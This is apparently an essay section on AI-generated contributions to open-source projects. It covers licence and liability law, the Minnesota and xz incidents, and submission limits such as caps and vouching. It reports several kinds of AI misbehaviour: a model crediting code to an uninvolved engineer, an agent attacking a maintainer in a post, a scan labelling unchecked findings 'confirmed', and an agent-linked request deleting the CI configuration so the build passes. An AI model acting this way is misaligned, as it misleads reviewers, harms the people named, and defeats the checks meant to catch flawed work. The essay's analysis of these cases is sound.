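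Several of the files named Mark Shinwell, of the trading firm Jane Street, as their author. Shinwell had worked on similar debugging support for OxCaml, the firm's version of OCaml, but he had no part in the request. When asked why Shinwell's name was there, Reymont answered, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in stein, 2025).

A false credit is a hidden flaw that tests won't find. Anyone who later had a question about those files would have written to Shinwell, who couldn't have known what the model had changed. His name also suggested that he had agreed to contribute the code. It may have been a clue to where the code came from, since a model that had reproduced parts of OxCaml might also have reproduced the author lines. One forum reply called the work largely a copy of OxCaml's and noted that both lacked the same features, which is rare in independent work.

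Reymont had an AI compare the two, and it reported substantial differences. This is weak evidence, because he had already accepted one false statement about authorship from an AI. Asking Shinwell before sending the request would have been a better check.

Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed the pull request. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, he objected to an automated tool assigning copyright to real people, but most of his reasons would have applied to correctly credited code. Nobody had discussed the design beforehand, the project was short of reviewers, and no maintainer was willing to take on the work. Reymont's promise couldn't change that, because the maintainers would have had to maintain the code for much longer than he was likely to. He wrote soon afterwards that he would work on his own projects, including a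 Lisp compiler that AI was already writing.

### What the law provides

Open-source licences leave most of the risk with whoever uses the software. The MIT licence provides the software "as is" and excludes the liability of "the authors or copyright holders". The Apache licence's disclaimer covers every contributor, but its limit on damages does not apply where the law requires liability, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Someone who deliberately added a flaw could therefore still be liable.

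These terms apply less clearly to AI-written code. No court seems to have decided whether submitting code that nobody has read is gross negligence. US copyright law requires a human author, so someone who only prompted a model may be neither an author nor a copyright holder. The MIT licence's wording may therefore not strictly protect them, though a court might well read it more generously. The clinic's patient never accepted any licence, which raises the separate question of whether a disclaimer can limit their claim at all.

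Two EU laws deal more directly with harm from software. The new Product Liability Directive covers injuries and other damage that defective software causes to individuals, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act covers security, and since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most of its other duties begin in December 2027. The table adds a second case, in which the patch let strangers read the clinic's records, because the missing appointment isn't a security flaw.

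| Party | Patient injured after a missed appointment (Product Liability Directive) | Security hole in the clinic software (Cyber Resilience Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer submitter | Exempt if the work is non-commercial | No duties for code given to someone else's project |
| Volunteer maintainer | Exempt if the project is non-commercial | No duties if the project is non-commercial |
| Foundation that supports the project | Exempt if its activity is non-commercial | Must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but faces no fines |
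| Company that sells the clinic software | Liable for a defect, even if it was not careless | Must check the components it uses and handle vulnerabilities; fines up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Maker of the AI coding tool | Untested for flaws in code that customers generate | Duties concern the security of the tool itself |

Most of the legal burden falls on the company that sold the software, although it neither wrote nor reviewed the patch. This is reasonable, since the company earns money from the library and can pay for testing or insurance. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it must also report any vulnerability it finds in an open-source component to the maintainer and share any fix it has developed.

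No court has yet applied the new directive to a flaw that an AI wrote. The patient would have to show that the software was defective and caused the illness. To claim against the toolmaker, they would probably also have to show that the coding tool itself was defective, when the submitter and the maintainer had each had a chance to catch the mistake. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

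Volunteers can't be certain of their position under ordinary negligence law either. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal let a company proceed with its claim that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to help it recover lost coins. The case ended before trial, so the court never decided whether that duty exists.

The law on agents like MJ Rathbun is also unsettled. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that owners and distributors of artificial agents can already be liable for some kinds of misuse. It suspects that society may sometimes want to hold highly adaptive agents themselves responsible. Holding the agent responsible would have done little for Shambaugh, because an agent has no money to pay damages and its operator can start another one under a new name.

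## How can a reviewer tell an honest mistake from carelessness or bad faith?

Someone who submits flawed code may have made an honest mistake, skipped the checks, cared only about a reward or planted the flaw, and the code can look the same in every case. Two incidents from before coding agents became common made open-source maintainers more cautious. In one, Linux kernel developers accused a contributor who meant no harm. In the other, a maintainer shared control of his project with someone who later planted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

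### Three bad patches and 435 suspects

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel five patches under two false names to test whether reviewers would notice deliberate flaws in what they called "hypocrite commits". The kernel's Technical Advisory Board (2021) describes each patch in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. One was an ordinary bug fix that a researcher sent from the wrong account. Another was supposed to be faulty, but the researchers had misunderstood how the driver worked, so the patch was correct and a maintainer accepted it. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of these three, though not always because they spotted the bug, according to an LWN article quoted on Slashdot (destinyland, *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*).

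That November, the researchers published a paper about the experiment. In April 2021 Aditya Pakki, a member of the same research group, sent another faulty patch, this time under his own name. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) describes what followed. Greg Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop "submitting known-invalid patches". Pakki answered that he had based his patches on the output of a new bug-finding program whose "sensitivity is obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman didn't believe him. He told maintainers to reject anything from the university's email addresses by default, and prepared to remove 190 of the university's earlier patches.

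Pakki seems to have been telling the truth. On 22 April the advisory board announced that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. Kernel developers then rechecked 435 commits linked to the university. They found that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and 25 had contained mistakes that had already been fixed. Most of the rest no longer mattered or predated the research group. The board thanked 85 developers for this work, according to a count by a reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

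The code was a poor guide to intent. One patch was correct although its authors meant it to be harmful, while Pakki's well-meant patches were so bad that one LWN reader called them "indistinguishable from bad faith". A commenter named viro (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, asked for evidence that malicious intent leaves any recognisable trace in a patch that would make it easier to catch than an innocent mistake.

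The sender's address was also a poor guide to intent. Edge suggests that maintainers may look less closely at a simple fix from a university. After the scandal, a university address became a reason to reject a patch. But the deceptive patches had come from Gmail accounts, so a ban on university addresses wouldn't have stopped them. A clear label on the patches might have helped Pakki more. One Slashdot commenter complained that the group hadn't disclosed that its patches came from an unvalidated tool. If reviewers had known this from the start, they would have had an innocent explanation for the poor quality.

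### Two years of good work

The xz backdoor shows how reputation can mislead. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a widely used file-compression project, as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending harmless, useful patches in October 2021. In 2022 other, probably fake, accounts complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. He told them he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

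In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in files used to test the compression software xz. Projects like xz often have such files, and nobody expects to be able to read them. An altered build script, included in the release package but not in the public repository, put the code into the finished program. On some Linux systems, the attacker could then run commands remotely without logging in. The attack failed because Freund (2024) noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and that a memory checker was reporting errors, then disclosed the backdoor in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

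Reviewers could hardly have inferred Jia Tan's intent from the earlier patches, which still look fine. Freund, quoted in a reply by Ivan Delalande, reasoned from several weeks of behaviour that Jia Tan was either involved or had lost control of their computer. Freund thought the second less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

Reputation is still useful evidence against carelessness, because a careless person is unlikely to produce two years of sound patches. It is weaker evidence against bad faith, because a patient attacker would spend those years earning trust, though few people who want a bounty or a line on a CV would go to that much trouble.

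### What evidence is left when an AI may be answering?

**Answers to specific questions.** A good explanation of why the submitter made a change no longer shows that they understand the code, because a model may have written it. A bad answer is more informative. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg's questions to people who submitted reports to curl often brought only effusive apologies, and that Stenberg concluded he was talking to "a proxy for a bot". A reviewer can learn more by asking about something outside the code, such as which program the submitter was running when the fault appeared, and requesting the log. Someone who met the fault can usually answer easily. A model can invent an answer, but the reviewer can check it against the log.

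Plausible answers misled people before AI too. When a memory checker reported errors in xz, Jia Tan replaced the files that contained the attack. Jia Tan said that the original files had used random data and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them. A reviewer could have tested that claim by asking for the program that generated the files and running it.

**A working reproducer** shows that a fault exists, whoever wrote the steps. It doesn't show why the submitter reported the fault or whether their patch is safe. A reproducer that fails is only weak evidence of carelessness, because the reviewer may have a different version or configuration. A reference to a trusted tool proves even less than a working reproducer. The Minnesota researchers cited syzbot, an automated system that finds kernel bugs, in one of their deliberately bad patches to make it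 more persuasive.

Invented evidence, such as a fake debugger session, no longer proves that the submitter lied, because a language model may have produced it without the submitter asking or noticing. Before language models, a person had to fake it deliberately. It still shows that nobody properly checked the report, which is a good reason to stop reading.

The same caution applies to claims of verification. The Mythos scan of curl listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", of which the curl team accepted one. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, three of the others were false positives about limitations that curl already documented, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg was amused that the AI had called its own findings confirmed. The word would have been much stronger evidence of carelessness or bad faith if a person had vouched for all five.

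A contributor's public record of activity across projects is harder to fake than a polite reply. Twenty similar requests to unrelated projects in one afternoon suggest that the contributor didn't study each one. They don't prove bad faith, since someone may have found the same real bug in 20 places. The record is also often too short to help. Raskin and colleagues found that one account had sent 52 of the requests that maintainers flagged as slop, but the median account had sent one.

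A single response to correction proves little about a contributor's good faith, as two of the Minnesota patches show. Both patches were deliberately wrong. A maintainer tried to teach the supposed beginner how to fix one of them, and the researchers ignored the advice. When another maintainer corrected the other patch, they admitted the error and apologised for the trouble, as an honest newcomer might.

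AI makes apologies even less informative. *Misaligned PRs* (2026) recalls that the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh later apologised too, and notes a new worry that people are posing as bots. What the submitter does next is better evidence. If a reviewer explains that a patch hides a symptom, and the next three patches also hide symptoms, the submitter is either not reading the reviews or not learning from them. That is a good reason to stop reviewing their work, but it doesn't show that they mean harm.

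### The reasons maintainers give

Maintainers seldom record a judgement about motive. Raskin and colleagues found 439 requests with no stated reason, 117 that merely looked AI-made, 141 where maintainers said the request broke an AI policy, and only 3 where they suspected malicious code. Maintainers could give more than one reason for the same request.

Most of the requests closed or labelled without a reason came from two projects, Transformers and Click. Without them, the number falls to 100. Raskin and colleagues suggest that maintainers may have been tired, followed a policy of not answering such requests, or discussed them privately. They also warn that people tend to justify an intuitive decision afterwards with a more respectable reason. Some of the 141 policy violations may therefore have begun with a maintainer's feeling that the text looked AI-made.

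Suspicion can arise halfway through a review. In *AI is making me paranoid about contributions*, a maintainer recalls that he was explaining to a contributor how to simplify some code when he noticed a comment describing what the next few lines obviously did. He associated such comments with language models and began to doubt that a person had written the code. He found other weak signs, but nothing conclusive.

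An act that looks like sabotage can have a more ordinary explanation. One request in the collection made the build pass by removing the configuration for the project's automated checks. An attacker might do that to hide something, but Raskin and colleagues take it as a possible sign that the submitter had lost control of an AI agent. One of the three suspicions of malice concerned binary files, which people can't easily read. Since the xz backdoor, maintainers have had good reason to examine such files closely, whoever sends them.

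Authors protested in about 73 requests (4.1%). Some questioned the decision or asked the maintainer to reopen the request, some denied using AI, and some lashed out. Raskin and colleagues are partly reassured by the low rate that maintainers weren't often mislabelling the work of inexperienced people.

This is weak reassurance, because a newcomer whose request closes without explanation has nothing specific to dispute and may leave, and someone the project has blocked may have no way to reply. If maintainers had wrongly labelled 10% of the requests, or about 178, and a quarter of those authors had protested, there would have been about 44 protests, fewer than the researchers found. The protests don't prove that the authors were right either, because a careless person can complain too. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the 73 had a good case.

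### How often would a fairly accurate suspicion be wrong?

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a project receives work from 1,000 newcomers. Its maintainers judge people well, suspecting 90% of those who deserve it and only 10% of those who don't. The table shows how much the result depends on how many of the newcomers deserve suspicion.

| Who the newcomers are | Rightly suspected | Wrongly suspected | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
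|---|---|---|---|
| 1 saboteur, 999 others | About 1 | About 100 | 99% |
| 100 careless, 900 careful | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 700 careless, 300 careful | 630 | 30 | 5% |

In the second row, most newcomers are careful, and half of the people the maintainers suspect have done nothing wrong. In the third row, most newcomers are careless, and 19 in 20 suspicions are right. The maintainers are equally good at telling careful newcomers from careless ones in both rows. The smaller share of wrong suspicions in the third row doesn't help a careful newcomer, who still has a one-in-ten chance of being suspected.

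When saboteurs are as rare as in the first row, an accusation of sabotage is almost always wrong, even if the suspicion behind it justifies a closer look, so reviewers have reason to be slow to accuse anyone. For carelessness, a project such as DataFusion may be closer to the third row, because Lamb believes most of its new requests had little or no human checking, though nobody has measured this.

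Maintainers can avoid many wrong accusations by asking a question before they act. In the second row, suppose they question all 180 suspects, and 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones answer well. Of the 72 who fail, 9 are careful, so the share of accusations that are wrong drops from a half to an eighth. Now suppose that, with AI's help, 90% of the careless ones also answer well. Then nine careful and nine careless people fail, and half of the accusations are wrong again. A question that a model can answer therefore takes up the maintainers' time without improving their judgement.

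### What should happen to the submitter?

A maintainer can often reject a flawed contribution without deciding whether the cause was a mistake, carelessness or bad faith. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* calls it "extractive" to send maintainers AI output that nobody has reviewed, because the maintainers then have to do that work. Under its "golden rule", LLVM should gain more from a contribution than it loses in reviewers' time. A well-meant contribution can fail that test. The kernel developers likewise set out to remove the flawed Minnesota patches regardless of intent. Motive matters more when a project considers punishing someone or rechecking their past work.

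Closing a request without comment takes the least effort. If the sender is only relaying messages to a model, an explanation just becomes the model's next prompt. But an honest newcomer who gets no explanation learns nothing and can't correct a misunderstanding. An automatic message can reduce this harm with little effort. Raskin and colleagues quote one from Electron that invites people to resubmit if they think the project closed their request in error. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks people who tested their change to include a screenshot or video. Both are simple forms of appeal, and a maintainer can inspect the screenshot or video, though it could be faked.

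A warning gives the submitter a chance to improve the work before maintainers take stronger action. Under the draft in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, if a contributor replies but doesn't make the change meaningfully less extractive, maintainers should ask moderators to lock the conversation. This sensibly puts more weight on the revised code than on an apology. But a warning also requires at least one more round of attention from maintainers, which a project with hundreds of open requests may not want to give a stranger.

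Bans make the most sense for repeated behaviour, as under Oxc's policy. Hora and colleagues report that OBS Studio, a video-streaming project, goes further and warns that even an "incorrect" submission may lead to a ban if its author used AI. Read literally, that would allow a ban for one honest mistake. The maintainers of Requests threaten to ban accounts that behave like bots, whether or not a person is behind them. This means they don't have to determine whether an account is automated, but a person who sends many similar fixes by hand could be banned.

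The Minnesota case is the best-documented false accusation among these incidents, and it shows the harm a hasty ban can do. Pakki replied that he would send no more patches, according to Slashdot's *Linux Bans University of Minnesota for Sending Buggy Patches*. The kernel developers had good reason to be angry with his colleagues. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers admitted that they hadn't asked permission for the 2020 experiment because maintainers would then have been on the lookout. But Pakki's own patches belonged to a different project.

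The accusation of bad faith was corrected more slowly and less prominently than it was made. A week after the advisory board's statement about good faith, Kroah-Hartman was still posting text that described commits from the university's addresses as "bad faith". When a developer asked whether the maintainers owed the university an apology, Kees Cook left that to Kroah-Hartman, but he agreed that the wording could have been better and suggested a version that separated intentional flaws from unintentional ones. An LWN reader complained that the board, in its report, wanted researchers to trust developers not to damage their reputations over mistakes, but recommended nothing to prevent such damage.

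curl threatened to add public ridicule to a ban for anyone who wasted the team's time on "crap reports". Public examples can teach other maintainers what a fabricated report looks like, and they deter people who care about their reputation. But ridicule hurts people who use their real names far more than people with disposable accounts. Some of the signs of AI writing that Stenberg mentions, such as perfect English and excessive politeness, could also fit a nervous newcomer who had asked a chatbot to correct their grammar. If the team ridicules the wrong person, deleting the post won't remove the copies.

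Ghostty's public denouncement list also blocks all future contributions from the people on it. The case for sharing such a list with other projects is that someone who sends slop to one project often sends it to others, and each maintainer would otherwise have to identify them separately. Sharing the list could save a lot of work if the entries are accurate and come with evidence, but a wrong decision by one maintainer can exclude a person from projects that have never seen their work.

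Raskin and colleagues, who study flagged requests, limited how many individual cases they cited because the "slop" label creates a lasting description of identifiable people. Shambaugh had the same concern about his own name after the agent attacked him in a post. He expected that anyone who found the post by searching for him would be confused about what had happened. Hora and colleagues say it remains unclear how measures such as bans affect legitimate contributors. A shared list would at least need to include the reason for each entry and give the person listed a way to challenge it. Projects that had copied an entry from Ghostty would also have to learn of any correction, or they would keep blocking someone Ghostty had cleared.

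## Do limits on who may submit help, and whom do they exclude?

Maintainers need time to work out why somebody sent a flawed patch, and they sometimes get it wrong. Many projects now avoid this by restricting submissions before anyone reads them. They may cap how many pull requests a person has open, accept them only from people the maintainers know, or make newcomers get approval first. These rules can shorten the queue, but they also stop people who have done nothing wrong.

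### GitHub's controls

*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that GitHub left pull requests open to everyone by default for 18 years. The first lasting restrictions came in February 2026 with *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (GitHub, 2026), and more followed.

| Date in 2026 | What maintainers gained |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Switch off pull requests, which also hides the existing ones, or let only people with write access open them |
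| 17 June | Cap how many requests anyone else may have open at once |
| 29 June | Let only collaborators open issues |
| 6 August | Set one cap for all of an organisation's repositories |
| 28 October | Exempt people from the cap automatically if their account is old enough or the project has merged enough of their work |

Under GitHub's June rules (2026), someone who reaches the cap has to wait until one of their open pull requests is closed or merged. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can put trusted people on a bypass list without giving them write access. Pull requests that an AI agent opens count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) introduced the organisation-wide setting. Chiang's column *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*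 (2026) covers the restriction on issues and the October exemptions.

### Do caps work?

DataFusion limits outside contributors to three open pull requests, not counting drafts, so prolific contributors have to choose which to submit. Lamb finds that their choices help him see what they care about. Under this limit, the account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours would have had to pick three.

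The easiest way to get around a cap is to open a second account or move to another project. GitHub admits that a limit in one repository doesn't stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of them, and says it is exploring controls that would. A sender can also wait for maintainers to close earlier requests. If they close bad ones within six hours, an account allowed three open requests at a time could still send 12 a day.

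Honest newcomers lose little under a cap. If a project takes four weeks to review each request, a cap of three open requests still allows about 39 a year, more than most newcomers would send. But much of the slop comes from people who send very few requests. The 1,786 flagged requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 accounts. Even if each account had been limited to one request ever, at least 60% of these requests would still have arrived.

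Maintainers quoted in GitHub's post like the caps. Nicholas Tindle, of the AI agent project AutoGPT, says the limit "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid, of the package manager Homebrew, says it lets his project keep accepting outside work at a manageable level. However, GitHub chose these quotations and published them within two weeks of launching the feature, when Tindle still only expected it to help with the backlog. The post includes no before-and-after figures for any project.

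DataFusion comes closest to a test of whether a cap on open pull requests works. Its backlog was still growing after the maintainers introduced the cap, though it might have grown faster without one. The number of first-time contributors had multiplied, and a cap that applies from the fourth open request doesn't limit people who send only one.

Lamb and his colleagues now also use a script to pick out accounts that send a great many requests, and maintainers close those accounts' requests much sooner if they ignore review comments or paste in unedited agent replies. The project's AI policy asks autonomous agents not to open requests without meaningful human oversight, which works only on agents that read it and comply. Moving the automated tests to contributors' own copies of the repository had the clearest result, because it ended the long waits for tests to start, and it is the only one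 of these changes that turns nobody away.

curl lowered its cap to two in October. Stenberg (2026), in his weekly email of 24 October, reported a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests over the previous month or so. Pull requests had been no trouble in January because, as Chiang recounts, nobody at curl spends time on one until it has passed all 200 automated jobs. By October that evidently wasn't enough. Contributors were pasting in long AI-written explanations, and Stenberg suspected that some didn't understand their own changes. He would rather they got each one right before sending more, so the cap applies whether or not they use AI.

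### Asking before coding

Some projects require an agreed issue before maintainers will look at any code. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, describes running into this rule as a newcomer to Excalidraw, a drawing program. He submitted code for new arrowheads, and the maintainers closed it and pointed him to their issues-first policy. He stayed because he wanted the arrowheads. The hard part was designing how users would choose one for each end of a line, and after several rounds of design he wrote a new version that the maintainers merged. Some of his code was wasted, but the rule saved the maintainers from reviewing a solution to the wrong problem.

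The maintainers of pi, an open-source coding agent, automatically close newcomers' issues as well as their pull requests, because a careless sender can have a model write either. Contributors need a maintainer's approval before opening a pull request, and anyone who ignores the contributor guide twice faces a permanent block.

The rule also relies on the issue being sound. Ruiz, who founded the drawing-software company tldraw, had set up a Claude Code command that expanded his hasty notes into full issues. Some of these described bugs that didn't exist, and outsiders' agents then sent well-formed patches to fix them. Ruiz points out that before AI, nobody would have put that much effort into such a poor issue.

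Ghostty requires new contributors to get a maintainer's approval before they submit changes. They post a short request, written in their own words and without AI, saying what they want to change and why. If a maintainer replies "!vouch", they can submit from then on. Ghostty automatically closes submissions from anyone without this approval. It keeps the approved names in a plain text file, in the format of Mitchell Hashimoto's *Vouch*, and a project can choose to trust the people on another project's list.

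Someone could get approved by having a model write their request in a plain style, or by submitting one good patch before many bad ones. But approval is useful to them and maintainers can revoke it, so the risk of losing it deters people a little better than a ban on a disposable account. This protection is weaker when projects share lists of approved contributors, because a careless person would only need approval from the most lenient project.

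### Should a project judge the sender or the work?

Caps, collaborator lists and vouching all depend on who is submitting, whereas a rule that the build must pass applies equally to newcomers and established contributors, and a computer can enforce it. The maintainers of Joplin, a note-taking app, currently close newcomers' code submissions without reading them. In the forum thread *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, a Persian speaker asks whether the pause applies to translations. It doesn't, because an automated check covers the translation file.

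For code, such a check catches much less. Maintainers gave a failed build as the reason in only 42 of the 1,786 requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, although they often gave no reason. The patches that tldraw received for imaginary bugs would have passed a test suite. A careless sender can also leave an agent running until every check passes, which removes the crudest errors but may produce a fix that hides a symptom.

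Reviewers say they care most about what a newcomer does during the review. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 respondents what would make a newcomer's AI-authored request credible. A professional response to the first feedback mattered a great deal to 82.4%, and evidence of testing beyond "it works for me" to 81.2%. Only 23.4% said the same of an active GitHub profile. Before reviewing a change from a suspected drive-by contributor, more than half would ask the contributor to show that they understood it, but only 12.6% would close the request because it looked like unmodified AI output.

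GitHub's exemption for older accounts therefore relies on something close to the evidence that reviewers value least. But an account's age takes no time to check, whereas somebody has to read a newcomer's reply. A maintainer with 500 open requests may not be able to judge them the way the surveyed reviewers prefer. It seems best for maintainers to let the tests run first, then ask one question about the change, and use the account's history only to decide what to read next.

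### Projects that write all the code themselves

In January 2026 Ruiz announced that tldraw would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. He doesn't object to AI code and expects his own team to write it. He argues that the hard part is understanding a problem and agreeing on a design. After that he can produce the code himself, so a stranger's version is worth little and still needs review. tldraw's *Contributing* asks people for bug reports and feature requests instead. If code would help explain an idea, contributors can put it in their own copy of the repository and link to it from an issue.

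MacManus reports that Flue, a framework for building agents, closes every outside pull request and reposts it as an issue if it concerns a bug, or as a discussion if it proposes a feature. At the related web framework Astro, agents reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and ask the person who reported it to confirm that it works, all before a maintainer looks. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June. Four weeks after setting up its own agents, the company said that its agents wrote 25 to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70 to 80% of issues. Figures for this kind of measure are rare, but an agent can close an issue without solving it.

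*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which a small core writes the code and everyone else contributes knowledge. OpenAI accepts outside code for Codex by invitation only. The maintainers of Ladybird, a web browser, accept no public pull requests but want testing, technical discussion and "reductions", the smallest examples that still show a fault. Maintainers' own agents can also introduce hidden flaws, though the person reviewing the code at least knows what they asked the agent to do.

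Users lose some influence under this arrangement. Someone who needed a feature the maintainers didn't care about could once write it and offer them the finished code, though they might still refuse it. Robles and German point out that this person can now only request the feature.

### Who gets turned away?

One person in the Joplin thread had just got a small fix working that made the Escape key close a toolbar panel in the editor. He asked whether the pause would likely end soon, and the maintainer couldn't say. Another, who describes himself as an experienced developer, had spent a long time on a feature that saves YouTube videos with their transcripts. The project closed his requests at once without review, and he was considering keeping his changes in a separate version.

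Joplin's maintainer doesn't like the policy either, but he has reviewed hundreds of drive-by requests and doubts that a gentler rule would work. He writes that people who want a line on a CV will say whatever maintainers want to hear about AI, and will have a model invent reasons for ignoring review comments. He expects people who care about Joplin to make themselves known on the forum. Many probably will, but this is harder on people who would rather send a fix without introducing themselves.

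A project can shut out occasional contributors and lose little code. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects and made 1.7% of the commits. It is harder to establish what share of those turned away are real people. Colas writes in *Ignore all previous instructions and ask the human* that one in every two or three requests from new contributors to Wagtail, a system for managing websites, seems to come from a robot. If that impression is right, closing all new contributors' requests unread would turn away one or two people for each robot.

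Nobody seems to have published figures on first-time contributors before and after a project introduced a limit. The best baseline is *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026), which covers 37 popular projects. Maintainers there label some tasks "good first issue" to help beginners start. They merged 61.9% of newcomers' pull requests for these tasks in the year to June 2023, but only 42.2% in the year to June 2025. They also gave the label to a smaller share of issues, 0.91% before January 2024 and 0.63% afterwards. Newcomers took up about 27% of the labelled tasks throughout.

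All of this happened before GitHub's 2026 controls, so a further fall since then wouldn't by itself show that the limits caused it. The cause of the earlier decline isn't clear. Two projects, Godot and the video downloader yt-dlp, used the label less around the time they took steps against spam, but others used it less without any visible change of policy. A few projects try to protect beginners by reserving good first issues for them. *You can contribute if you* (2026) found six that do this, including LLVM and Firefox.

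The harm to the projects themselves may take years to appear, because most of today's reviewers started as newcomers. In *What does it mean to be a project that is welcoming*, betatim, a scientific Python maintainer, thinks there are now too many beginners for each reviewer and knows no way to get more reviewers except patience and personal mentoring. A limit gives reviewers time to mentor, but it can also keep out the people they would have mentored. Vouching also adds a bias. Robles and German warn that people tend to form ties with others like themselves, so the next generation of maintainers may resemble the current one.

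### Would limits have stopped the worst attacks?

Chiang argues that limits reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. The xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, both reached users through releases from already trusted developer accounts. Chiang worries that projects will mistake a limit on submissions for a security measure.

This is clearly right about Shai-Hulud, because a worm that publishes from a maintainer's account doesn't need to open a pull request. The xz case is less clear, since the attacker began as an outsider. A cap wouldn't have deterred such a patient attacker, and the maintainer would probably have vouched for them within months. Refusing all outside code would have blocked that route, but also left an overstretched maintainer without help.

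Rules that reward a good record may encourage attackers to build one. Afroz and colleagues quote a warning on Reddit that people are already creating realistic GitHub profiles for use in such attacks. But GitHub's exemptions give attackers little, because being exempt from the cap only lets someone propose more changes, not merge them.

Controls on who can merge code and publish releases matter much more than limits on who can submit code. A project could require a second maintainer to approve every release and compare it with the public code. That would have made the xz attack harder, because the compromised release differed from the public code, and it would also help against a stolen account. But a project that has stopped accepting newcomers' code has fewer ways to find a second maintainer.
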